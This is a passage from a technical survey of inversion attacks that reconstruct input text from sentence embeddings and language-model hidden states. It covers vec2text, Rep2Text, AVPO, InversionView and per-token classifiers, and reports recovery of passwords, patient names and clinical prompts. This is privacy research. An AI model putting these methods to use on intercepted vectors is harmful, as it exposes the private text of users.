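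In one example, the target is a Wikipedia sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had him born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second, with a similarity of 0.99, had the right year but the wrong day and town. The third was missing only a comma, which the fourth restored. Similarity rose by only about 0.01 from the second guess to the fourth, so the corrector has to work from very small differences.

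Morris and colleagues tested an open embedding model, GTR-base, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, in percent, was:

| Stage | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 correction | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 corrections | 40.2 | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 corrections | 40.6 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
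| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0 | 60.9 | 8.0 |

Most of the method's accuracy comes from re-embedding each guess. In a separate test without beam search, the corrector got 52.0% of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, but a corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess got 4.2%. The first guess has little effect on accuracy. Starting from random tokens, the method reached 50.0% after 20 rounds, against 51.6% from a proper first guess.

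Exact match fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at 81 tokens. If token errors were independent, the first figure would imply 98.5% accuracy per token, which would give about 28% exact match at 81 tokens. Accuracy per token must therefore have fallen too, plausibly because a vector of fixed size has to represent more text. The inverter still recovered most of the words at 81 tokens, with a token F1 of 84. On news articles of 128 tokens, the longest texts in the study, token F1 was 51.5.

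Vec2text also inverted embeddings of 32-token clinical notes in which other researchers had inserted invented patient names. It recovered 89.2% of full names, compared with 10.8% for the first guess alone, but reconstructed only 26.0% of the notes exactly.

### Reproductions and newer embedding models

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* repeats the main vec2text experiments with the inverters that Morris and colleagues released. Exact match was 94.0% on GTR-base at 32 tokens and 8.1% on ada-002 at 81 tokens. Both figures agree with the original results, but the experiments did not test the procedure for training the inverters.

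The reproduction could not check the 60.9% result for short ada-002 texts, because the inverter trained on 32-token texts is unpublished. The available inverter, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, scored 4.8%. The reproduction attributes this to sensitivity to text length. But the same inverter had a BLEU score of 95.1 on questions from Quora, which average 16 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. The 32-token test texts are passages cut off at that length, often mid-sentence, and an inverter trained mainly on complete passages may handle those badly. The reproduction's scores on unfamiliar datasets were also often lower than the original's.

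A new test used passwords from a 2015 leak. The ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of easy ones such as "mafia4", 22% of medium ones such as "huevos1998" and 4% of hard ones. A decoding model without the embedding would almost never produce "huevos1998", so the embedding must contain much of its spelling. The GTR-base inverter recovered no passwords, and the reason is unclear.

In 2026, Elaasar and Lopes trained new vec2text inverters for two current commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. They trained on 8.8 million web passages and tested on 800 short texts of each kind. The OpenAI model was the easiest to invert on every kind of text. Its inverter reconstructed 47.4% of health instructions exactly, compared with 31.6% for mistral-embed and 14.8% for GTR-base. On code snippets, the rates were 9.8%, 7.0% and 6.0%.

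Elaasar and Lopes obtained these figures with a small search budget of five corrections and no beam search. They recovered 9.0% of their passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, whereas Morris and colleagues recovered 92.0% of Wikipedia passages. The training texts also differ, so the search budget may not account for the whole gap. But beam search more than doubled the exact-match rate in the original experiments, and a determined attacker would use it.

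Elaasar and Lopes also had a language model paraphrase the general instructions, and the exact-match rate on the OpenAI model fell from 24.5% to 19.8%. Even if an embedding held only meaning, the decoding model could still produce some exact matches, because it would often choose the most common wording. It would match paraphrases less often, since they tend to use less common wording. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the embedding and trained each inverter only once, so we can't tell from their data how much of the exact matching came from this effect and how much from information about wording in the embedding.

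### Why hidden states are a different problem

Embedding models and language models learn different tasks. Song and Raghunathan give a typical objective for an embedding model. It sees a sentence $x_a$, its true neighbour $x_b$ and a set $N$ of unrelated sentences, and training maximises

$$\log \frac{\exp(\phi(x_b)\cdot\phi(x_a))}{\sum_{x \in \{x_b\}\cup N}\exp(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_a))}$$

Suppose "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday" comes before "She loved the trams there". To pick the second sentence out of 800 others, as in these experiments, the model has to encode who travelled and where in a single vector, because it has nothing else to compare. A language model's last-token vector doesn't have to hold this information, because the model can still attend to earlier positions.

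Pooling also affects how much text can be recovered. Song and Raghunathan's BERT and ALBERT embeddings had no such training, and inverters still recovered many of the input words from them. An average includes the vector at every position, including the one at "Lisbon", while the last token's vector holds only what attention has brought to it. Li and colleagues argue that pooling can map different sentences to the same embedding, which makes exact inversion impossible in principle, but Morris and colleagues saw no sign of such collisions in practice. In GPT-style models, the last-token vector almost surely determines the text, but the text is hard to recover from it.

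Vec2text also depends on the geometry that embedding training creates. When its guesses moved closer to the target in cosine similarity, their wording nearly always did too, so the corrector could use each comparison to tell whether its guesses were improving. Next-word training does not reward a language model for arranging its hidden states this way. On GTR-base embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages, vec2text's first guess alone had a token F1 of 0.67, compared with the 0.29 that Zhao and colleagues got with vec2text on a Llama model's last-token vectors.

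InvBERT is the closest precedent for reconstructing text from the vectors at all positions, but BERT is trained to fill in masked words, so its vector at each position is trained to identify the word at that position. In a GPT-style model, each vector is trained to predict the next word, so if "on" follows "Lisbon", the vector at "Lisbon" is trained to predict "on".

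## Inverters that read a single hidden state

Zhao and colleagues built two inverters that read only the hidden state of a text's last token. *Rep2Text* trains its inverter only to reproduce the original words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, from September 2026, first trains its inverter the same way, then trains it further by comparing the inverter's own attempts with each other. Both inverters have an adapter and a decoding model, but the adapters work differently.

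### From one vector to several

A decoding model reads a sequence of input vectors, so the adapter has to make several vectors out of one. The *Rep2Text* adapter is a network of two layers with a skip path around them. Let $h$ be the hidden state and $k$ the number of input vectors to produce. The two layers compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{GELU}(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b_1), \qquad h_2 = W_2 h_1 + b_2$$

LN rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard range. GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, which lets the network compute more than a linear map. Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$. The adapter then cuts the long vector $h_2$ into $k$ equal pieces, $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_k$, and adds each piece to the hidden state itself:

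$$x_i = \mathrm{LN}(W_s h + g_i\,\tilde{x}_i), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, k$$

The term $W_s h$ is the skip path. If the target model and the decoding model use vectors of the same width, $W_s$ leaves $h$ unchanged. Otherwise, it is a learned projection from one width to the other. The gate $g_i$ is a single learned number that sets how much of piece $i$ to mix in. If every gate were zero, the decoding model would receive $k$ identical copies of the hidden state.

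Suppose the text has 16 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B is both the target model and the decoding model. Then $h$ has 4,096 numbers, $h_1$ has 2,048, and $h_2$ has 65,536, which is enough for 16 input vectors. The adapter has about 143 million weights, nearly all of them in $W_2$. The decoding model's roughly eight billion weights stay fixed.

Zhao and colleagues set $k$ to the number of tokens in the text. In their tests, scores rose as $k$ went from 1 to 16 and fell at 32, while widening the first layer made little difference. An attacker who intercepts a single vector doesn't know how long the text is, so they would have to guess $k$.

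The decoding model receives the $k$ vectors, followed by a system prompt and a question. The system prompt describes the input as representing the last token of a text at a fixed layer, and includes an instruction to reproduce that text as exactly as possible, without rephrasing. The question varies, and one version is "What kind of sentence or phrase could generate this vector?"

Some single-vector inverters do not use such an adapter. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes two single-vector inverters. One is a T5 model trained with the vec2text code. The other is a Llama 3 model that receives the hidden state directly in its input and is trained to output the original prompt.

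### Training on the original words

*Rep2Text* uses teacher forcing with one change to the usual loss. Ordinary training pushes the inverter to put all its probability on the true token $s_t$ at each position. Label smoothing softens that target to

$$q_t(v) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[v = s_t] + \frac{\alpha}{|V|}$$

for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, with $\alpha = 0.075$. Training then minimises

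$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} q_t(v)\,\log p(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_k,\ \mathrm{prompts},\ s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

If the true next token is "Lisbon", the target gives it a probability of about 0.925 and spreads the remaining 0.075 evenly over the whole vocabulary, so each wrong token gets a probability below one in a million. Zhao and colleagues use this target, which does not reward complete certainty, to discourage overconfidence and help the inverter with vectors it has not seen.

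The training set contained 640,000 Wikipedia passages, with one vector per passage. Training only the adapter took about seven hours on two GPUs. Results improved with more passages, but the improvement was leveling off by the end. Doubling the training set from 320,000 to 640,000 passages raised token F1 only from 0.477 to 0.505.

After training the adapter alone, they also tried training it together with a LoRA on the decoding model, using another 960,000 passages and another 12 hours. ROUGE-1 rose by 0.03, ROUGE-2 by 0.05 and ROUGE-L by 0.04, while the measures of meaning barely changed. They conclude that the adapter accounts for most of the performance, and they kept the decoding model frozen in all their other experiments. Some of the small gain may come from extra training data rather than from tuning the decoding model, because the tuned version was trained on more than twice as many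 passages.

On 1,000 held-out passages of 16 tokens, the average ROUGE-1 was between 0.45 and 0.64, depending on the target model, the decoding model and the layer. Google's Gemma-7B scored 0.64 at its best layer, and every other combination scored between 0.45 and 0.55. ROUGE-2 was between 0.25 and 0.42, so the inverters recovered individual words more often than pairs of neighbouring words.

ROUGE-1 scores vary widely between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.25. One inverter reproduced a sentence about predatory, venomous snails of the genus *Conus* word for word. It turned a passage about the 2017 NCAA Division I softball tournament into one about the 2018 women's soccer tournament, and that reconstruction still scored 0.61 in ROUGE-1.

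### Comparison with vec2text

Zhao and colleagues also adapted vec2text, the guess-and-correct method for sentence embeddings, to last-token hidden states. They trained its first-guess model and corrector on the same Wikipedia data, then tested it and *Rep2Text* on passages of up to 32 tokens. In this comparison, *Rep2Text* used Qwen-2.5-14B as its decoding model.

| Target model | Inverter | ROUGE-1 | Token F1 | BLEU | Entity score | Topic score |
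|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Rep2Text | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | vec2text, first guess | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | vec2text, 50 corrections | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rep2Text | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vec2text, first guess | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vec2text, 50 corrections | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

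The *Rep2Text* inverter scores higher than the other method on token F1 and on both scores from the GPT-4.1-mini judge, and about the same on ROUGE-1 and BLEU. Its lead is much larger on clinical notes, which neither method saw in training.

Vec2text's corrector, which produced most of the accuracy on sentence embeddings, does not help with hidden states of the last token. One test passage introduces Phil LaMarr, an American actor born on January 24, 1967. Vec2text's first output named him David A. Smith, born on December 16, 1964. After 50 rounds of correction, the name was the same and the birth date was August 24, 1964. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these hidden states give the corrector a weaker signal than sentence embeddings do.

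The comparison doesn't isolate the design of the inverter, because vec2text generated text with T5-base, which is far smaller than Qwen-2.5-14B. Zhao and colleagues reply that size matters little, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters decoded at least as well as the Qwen model, but T5-base is much smaller than that Llama model too. Vec2text also gave its decoding model 16 input vectors, while *Rep2Text* used 32, and tests by Zhao and colleagues had shown that this number affects the score.

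### An adapter with attention

The inverter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* belongs to a method called AVPO, short for Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization. Its adapter always produces 64 input vectors, or soft tokens, whatever the length of the text. It first maps the hidden state to eight context vectors, each as wide as the decoding model's input:

$$C = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{reshape}(W_c h + b_c)\big)$$

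The adapter also holds 64 query vectors $Q^{(0)}$, which training sets and which are the same for every text. In each of two layers, the queries read from the context vectors:

$$\tilde{Q}^{(r)} = Q^{(r-1)} + \mathrm{MHA}\big(\mathrm{LN}(Q^{(r-1)}),\, \mathrm{LN}(C),\, \mathrm{LN}(C)\big)$$

$$Q^{(r)} = \tilde{Q}^{(r)} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{Q}^{(r)})\big)$$

MHA is multi-head attention, which transformer layers use to mix information between positions. Each query computes weights over the eight context vectors and adds a weighted mixture of them to itself. FFN is a small feed-forward network. After the second layer and a final normalisation, the 64 queries become the 64 soft tokens. The adapter needs several context vectors because attention weights add up to one, so every query would give a single vector a weight of 1 and receive the same information.

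In a stage they call supervised reconstruction, Zhao and colleagues trained this adapter together with a LoRA on the decoding model. They used 165,760 texts of up to 64 tokens from six sources: Wikipedia, news, scientific articles, emotional sentences and tweets, chat requests, and instructions that set a persona. The loss also covers the marker that ends a text, so the inverter learns when to stop. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the source of the hidden states (layer 31) and the decoding model, the inverter's overall score after this stage was 0.458, the average of its gist and detail scores.

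That was lower than the 0.492 of a competing method that uses the same kind of adapter but learns to answer questions about the vector directly. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest this is because the questions teach the competing method which facts are worth extracting, whereas supervised reconstruction weights every token equally, so an error on "the" counts as much as an error on "Lopez".

### Choosing between two attempts

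Preference optimisation tackles this by scoring whole reconstructions. For each training vector, the inverter writes eight candidates. Each candidate $\hat{x}$ of an original $x$ then gets a reward

$$R(x,\hat{x}) = 0.35\,G(x,\hat{x}) + 0.35\,D(x,\hat{x}) + 0.30\,A(x,\hat{x})$$

where $G$ is the gist score, $D$ the detail score and $A$ the anchor F1, all from 0 to 1. If the original contains no names or numbers, the reward uses only the other two terms, with their weights scaled up.

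For example, the original sentence might be "Maria Lopez paid 240 euros to the clinic in Porto on 3 May", and the detail question might ask how much she paid. The candidate "Maria Silva paid 250 euros to the clinic in Lisbon on 3 May" has an anchor F1 of 0.5 and a detail score of 0. The candidate "Someone paid 240 euros to a clinic in Porto" has only two anchors, but both are correct, so its anchor F1 is also 0.5, and its detail score is 1. If the judge gives each a gist score of 0.75, their rewards are 0.41 and 0.76, respectively.

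The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred output $z^+$, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output $z^-$. The pair enters the training set if the rewards differ by more than 0.2 and the preferred output's anchor F1 is at least as high as the rejected output's. The two sentences about Maria meet both conditions. An output made up mostly of repeated phrases can serve as the rejected output but not as the preferred one.

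Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right)\right]$$

$\pi(z \mid h)$ is the probability that the inverter assigns to the whole output $z$ given the hidden state $h$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the inverter from before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the inverter and its copy assign the same probabilities, so the inner bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

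With $\beta = 0.1$, as in AVPO, the loss falls slowly. If the preferred output has become about 22,000 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely, the bracket is 20 and the loss is still 0.13. Training can therefore move the inverter a long way from its starting point. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can also fall while the preferred output becomes less likely, provided the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability then moves to outputs that nobody scored.

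Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure for up to six rounds. In each round, the latest inverter generated new candidates and served as the new reference. The researchers used a validation set to choose which round to report. Across all their experiments, generating and scoring candidates took 755 GPU-hours, compared with 229 for DPO training.

### Gains and repetition

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decoding its own hidden states, four rounds raised the overall score from 0.458 to 0.608.

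| Stage | Gist | Detail | Overall | Share of outputs with heavy repetition | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reconstruction | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.006 | 27 |
| After 1 round of DPO | 0.480 | 0.541 | 0.511 | 0.163 | 43 |
| After 4 rounds of DPO | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.608 | 0.284 | 49 |

Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gain from DPO. Zhao and colleagues trained with five random seeds in a smaller setting, where Qwen3-4B decoded its own hidden states. One round of DPO improved the gist score by 0.089 on average and the detail score by 0.070, with standard deviations of about 0.01. Qwen3-4B also decoded Llama's hidden states slightly better than Llama did, with an overall score of 0.624.

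Two features of the experiment may inflate the gain, however. First, Qwen3-32B answers the questions and grades the answers both for the training rewards and in the final test, so the inverter may have learned to suit that model. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because the score still rose from 0.64 to 0.77 over the four rounds when GPT-4.1-mini graded answers about the intent of harmful requests. Qwen3-32B still wrote those answers, though. Second, the outputs grew from 27 to 49 words, and a longer text gives the answering model more chances to find something that fits the question.

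After four rounds, 28.4% of the outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 0.6%. In one reconstruction of a clinical note about chest pain, the patient "presents with symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of" and so on. After one round, the 13.4% of outputs that had become repetitive accounted for about 70% of the drop in the Llama inverter's detail score on Wikipedia texts.

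The filter on preferred outputs evidently didn't prevent this. It uses the same threshold as the repetition measure, so a text in which everything appears twice can pass, and the gist and detail rewards don't penalise the duplicate.

In every round, though, the inverter almost never gave the same output for two different texts, so its outputs were not stock answers.

### Which rewards matter

Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B inverter for one round with different mixtures of gist ($G$), detail ($D$) and anchor ($A$) rewards to see what each reward contributes.

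| Reward | Gist | Detail | Anchor F1 | Heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised reconstruction) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.008 |
| $G$ | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 0.031 |
| $D$ | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 | 0.015 |
| $A$ | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 0.012 |
| $0.5G + 0.5D$ | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.211 | 0.048 |
| $0.7G + 0.3A$ | 0.344 | 0.400 | 0.228 | 0.013 |
| $0.35G + 0.35D + 0.3A$ | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 0.046 |
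| $0.15G + 0.15D + 0.7A$ | 0.311 | 0.400 | 0.241 | 0.074 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred outputs only | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.006 |

The gist reward alone gave the best gist and detail scores, including a higher detail score than the detail reward gave, but it lowered anchor F1 from 0.232 to 0.201. An inverter can evidently get better at preserving what is needed to answer questions about a text while getting worse at reproducing its names and numbers. The anchor reward alone raised anchor F1 by only 0.010 and left the other scores almost unchanged.

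Zhao and colleagues chose the mixture of all three rewards as a compromise default. The table only weakly supports including the detail reward. Compared with $0.7G + 0.3A$, the default improved the detail score by 0.003 and lowered the gist score by 0.010, which is no more than the variation between random seeds. Heavy repetition was more than three times as common with the default.

They had narrowed down the mixtures beforehand by checking which pairs of outputs each one would select. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 on the anchor reward, with the rest split between gist and detail, selected the same pair for 97.8% of the inputs that qualified under both. An equal mixture of gist and detail agreed with the anchor reward alone on only 14.2%. Small changes in the weights therefore affect the selection much less than the choice of what to reward.

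The last row of the table is a control for the possibility that DPO helps only because it trains the inverter on good outputs, the best of eight attempts for each vector. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the inverter on the preferred outputs from the default mixture, without the rejected ones. The gist score rose by 0.003, compared with 0.080 for DPO on the same mixture, so they conclude that the gain comes from the contrast with the rejected outputs. The control also had the highest anchor F1 and the least repetition in the table. An attacker who cares mainly about names and numbers would do slightly better with it than with DPO. Its low repetition also suggests that the repetition under DPO comes from training against rejected outputs, which can move probability to texts outside the pairs.

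### Many inputs for one vector

These inverters all try to recover the exact input text. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead wanted to know what information a vector carries, which they defined by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same vector. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give almost identical vectors at some point in a model, while sentences about other people do not, the vector there encodes that the subject is John and little else.

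Formally, let $f(x)$ be the vector that input $x$ produces at the chosen place in the model, and let $z$ be the vector under study. The set of interest, which they call the $\epsilon$-preimage, is

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ a threshold that the researcher chooses. They mostly used the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of $z$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The threshold has to be above zero because, as Nikolaou and colleagues prove, distinct texts almost surely give distinct last-token vectors. With $\epsilon = 0$, the set for such a vector would usually contain only the original text, and comparing its members would reveal nothing.

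No one can list every possible input, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose them. It works as follows:

1. They run many inputs through the target model and record the vectors.
2. A small transformer learns to write each input from its vector, with an ordinary language-modelling loss. One decoder handles vectors from many places in the target model, and an extra embedding tells it where each vector comes from.
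3. For the vector under study, the decoder writes hundreds of inputs. To make them more varied, Huang and colleagues sample at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and add random noise to the vector.
4. They run every sample through the target model and measure how far its vector is from $z$.
5. A person compares the samples inside the threshold with those outside and looks for what the inside ones share.

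The fourth step corrects the decoder's mistakes by excluding any sample that produces a distant vector, however plausible the sample looks. This step requires access to the target model, and it can't reveal matching inputs that the decoder never writes. If the decoder left out a whole group of these, the vector would seem to carry more information than it does. Huang and colleagues therefore listed all inputs in one of their tasks to check for gaps, and in other experiments tested inputs they had constructed as counterexamples.

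The simplest example is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it has to answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. For an input with three g's, the samples inside the threshold at the target letter, halfway through the first layer, all have "g" as the target, but some contain four g's instead of three. After that layer's feed-forward network, all of them contain three. At the colon in the second layer, the count is still three, but the target letter varies, with "c" or "m" in place of "g". The model has kept the count it needs for its answer and dropped most of the information about the letter.

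An inverter that outputs a single text would have to give some letter at the colon, and a reader couldn't tell whether that letter came from the vector or was a guess. Sampling many texts shows the difference, because the letter varies across samples while the count stays the same.

The conclusions depend on the threshold. Huang and colleagues studied a vector for the sum 550 + 737 in a model that adds three-digit numbers. Under the strictest threshold, every sample had 5 and 7 as the first digits of the two numbers, in that order. A looser threshold also admitted samples with those digits swapped, and under the loosest, the samples had only the 5 in common. They argue that these interpretations are consistent and differ only in how much detail they leave out.

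Another case from the same model shows that a decoder can read information the model doesn't use. For 982 + 347, the researchers sampled inputs for the hidden state at the plus sign after the first layer. The closest samples all had a first number starting with 98, which suggests that the vector encodes those digits. But the vectors at that position were never more than 0.0184 apart for any two inputs, well below the usual threshold of 0.1. When the researchers replaced the vector with its average over all test inputs, the model's predictions barely changed. An eavesdropper could still use such a trace to learn about the input, but it doesn't help explain the model's behaviour.

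In GPT-2 small, Huang and colleagues also applied InversionView to the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 heads that help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The InversionView results suggested a different role for only three of them. The largest model Huang's team studied was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A person still has to read the samples for each vector, and the team expects larger models to need better ways of narrowing down which components to inspect.

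### Scoring a description by rebuilding the vector

InversionView checks a text by computing its vector, but its decoder learns from the original inputs. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder doesn't use the original text. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of a hidden state $h$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and computes a vector $\hat{h}(z)$. Training reduces the average of $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$, so a good description lets the reconstructor rebuild the vector. The original text is used only in a preliminary stage, where both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. After that stage, the rebuilt vectors explained 30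 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states, and the main stage raised this to between 60 and 80%.

The description can therefore mention things that aren't in the text. In one test, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 was the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of the line break after it mentioned a rabbit, which isn't in the prompt but which the model went on to write as its rhyme. An inverter trained to copy the original text would be penalized for that word. But a description can make false claims about the text even if the vector can be rebuilt from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made many false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Deleting a true claim from a description usually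 hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

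## Inverters that read the hidden states of every token

Given the hidden states for "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday", an all-position inverter can recover "Lisbon" mainly from the vector at that token, rather than having to reconstruct the whole sentence from the last vector. Designs that use this range from a table lookup that needs no training to a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters.

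### Reading each vector separately

Early in the model, the layers have added few updates to a token's embedding. If these are small compared with the embedding, the vector still points roughly in the embedding's direction. An attacker who has the embedding matrix can compare the vector with every row $E_v$ and pick the closest:

$$\hat{x}_i = \arg\max_v \cos(h_i^l, E_v)$$

*Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this lookup Hotmap Embed Inversion. It works well in early layers but poorly in late ones, where many updates have accumulated. Its token F1 was 26 out of 100 at layer 30 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B, and 40 at the last of the 28 layers in ChatGLM-6B, a bilingual model.

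Their second lookup, Base Embed Inversion, uses the output matrix, which the model applies only after its last layer. The attacker multiplies the hidden state by this matrix and takes the token with the highest score. At the same two layers, it reached a token F1 of 20 and 39. On Llama-2, though, its scores rose steadily with depth, which is odd if traces of the input fade in later layers. Wan and colleagues suggest that differences between the two architectures explain this. The metric may also be responsible. Late in a model, the output matrix gives the model's prediction of the next token, so it might return "to" at "flew" and "Lisbon" at "to". Each predicted token is one position early, but token F1 ignores order and counts it as a match.

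Unlike the two lookups, a classifier learns from examples. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, trained classifiers to predict each token from its own vector. Their attacker hosts some layers of a model that several participants run together. The attacker doesn't know the weights of the earlier layers, but can collect training pairs by submitting texts.

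A classifier can work as an inverter even though each vector depends on all the tokens before it. Earlier inverters used transformers because of that dependence. Luo and colleagues measured how much the earlier tokens matter by running "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, then comparing the vectors after layer 1 at each position. The first three vectors must be identical, since attention doesn't use later tokens. The gap was large at the fourth position, where the animal is, and far smaller at "sitting" and the words after it, although those vectors can reflect the animal too. So in early layers, each vector mostly reflects its own token.

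A classifier of this kind minimises

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid h_i^l)$$

This loss doesn't depend on the preceding tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}$, unlike the loss for an inverter that writes text, so a mistake at "Anna" can't spread to "flew". Text length doesn't matter either, because the classifier handles a thousand vectors the same way as ten. Luo and colleagues contrast this with transformer inverters, which need a lot of data and computation to handle long texts.

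Three attackers were tested on Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5, GPT-2 and BERT. The first can submit unlimited queries and has texts of the same kind as the victim's prompts. The second has only texts of another kind, and synthesises extra hidden states to make up for the mismatch. Both recovered more than 90% of the prompts' content in most settings. The third has a limited number of queries and no collection of texts. It first identifies key words by nearest-neighbour search and semi-supervised learning, then fills in the rest with a beam search, and its accuracy was usually above 50%. All three attackers recovered more from early layers than from late ones.

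A classifier that reads one vector can't use information held in the others. Attention copies information about "Lisbon" into the vectors at "on" and "Friday". Larger inverters can also read those vectors, which may help them recover "Lisbon" when its own vector has become hard to read.

### Translating hidden states into text

In their generation-based attack, Dong and colleagues treat the sequence of hidden states as a foreign language and train a translation model on it. The attack suits someone, such as a safety auditor, who can observe the hidden states but not the weights.

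Such an attacker first checks whether the target is a variant of a known open model. The test uses autoencoders, small networks that compress a vector and rebuild it. One trained on Llama-3's hidden states rebuilds those of most Llama-3 variants well and those of unrelated models badly. If there is a match, the attacker can imitate the target with the open model and run a search on the imitation, but on mental-health counselling prompts this gave a token F1 of 43 at best. The generation-based attack doesn't need a match. It has three steps:

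1. The attacker submits texts to the target model and records the hidden states of all their tokens at one layer.
2. A projection module maps each vector to the width that T5-base, an encoder-decoder language model, expects as input.
3. T5's encoder reads the whole sequence of projected vectors, and its decoder writes the text.

The encoder can therefore use the vector at "Friday" when it interprets the one at "Lisbon". The projection module adjusts the width of the vectors and also has to convert them, since they were made for predicting the next token, into something the encoder can interpret. On hidden states from the middle of GPT-2, the module improved F1 by 32.81%.

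Dong and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain when the method should work. The inverter looks for the most probable text given the hidden states $h$, which is

$$\arg\max_x\; p(h \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The first factor depends on the target model, which the attacker can't change. The second is the inverter's prior over texts, which comes from its training data. They conclude that the attacker should train on texts as similar as possible to the victim's prompts. With a perfect inverter, the prior would hardly matter, because different texts almost always give different hidden states and $p(h \mid x)$ alone would identify the text. The prior matters here because the inverter has learned $p(h \mid x)$ only approximately, from a limited number of examples.

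In their first experiment, they trained T5 on Instruction-2M, a collection of short instructions, to reconstruct text from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On unseen instructions from the same collection, which averaged 26 tokens, token F1 was 96.9 and exact match was 61%. Their own search attacks did worse on short texts, even though those attacks had access to the model's weights. The inverter scored lower on other collections, with an F1 of 65.8 on NoRobots, a set of requests on general topics that average 89 tokens, and 72.9 on SyntheticGPT, whose texts average 177 tokens. Length can't be the only cause of the drop, because the SyntheticGPT texts are longer than those in NoRobots but scored higher.

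### Medical and coding prompts

For long prompts, Dong and colleagues trained new inverters on the 9,485 texts in NoRobots, and tested them on the 100 longest prompts from each of two collections. One consists of questions to mental-health counsellors and the other of programming problems. They also varied the maximum length of the training texts. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 as the target, the scores out of 100 were:

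| Maximum training length (tokens) | Counselling, token F1 | Counselling, BLEU | Coding, token F1 | Coding, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 55.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 3.7 |
| 512 | 90.8 | 79.4 | 60.4 | 21.0 |
| 1,024 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 55.6 | 18.1 |

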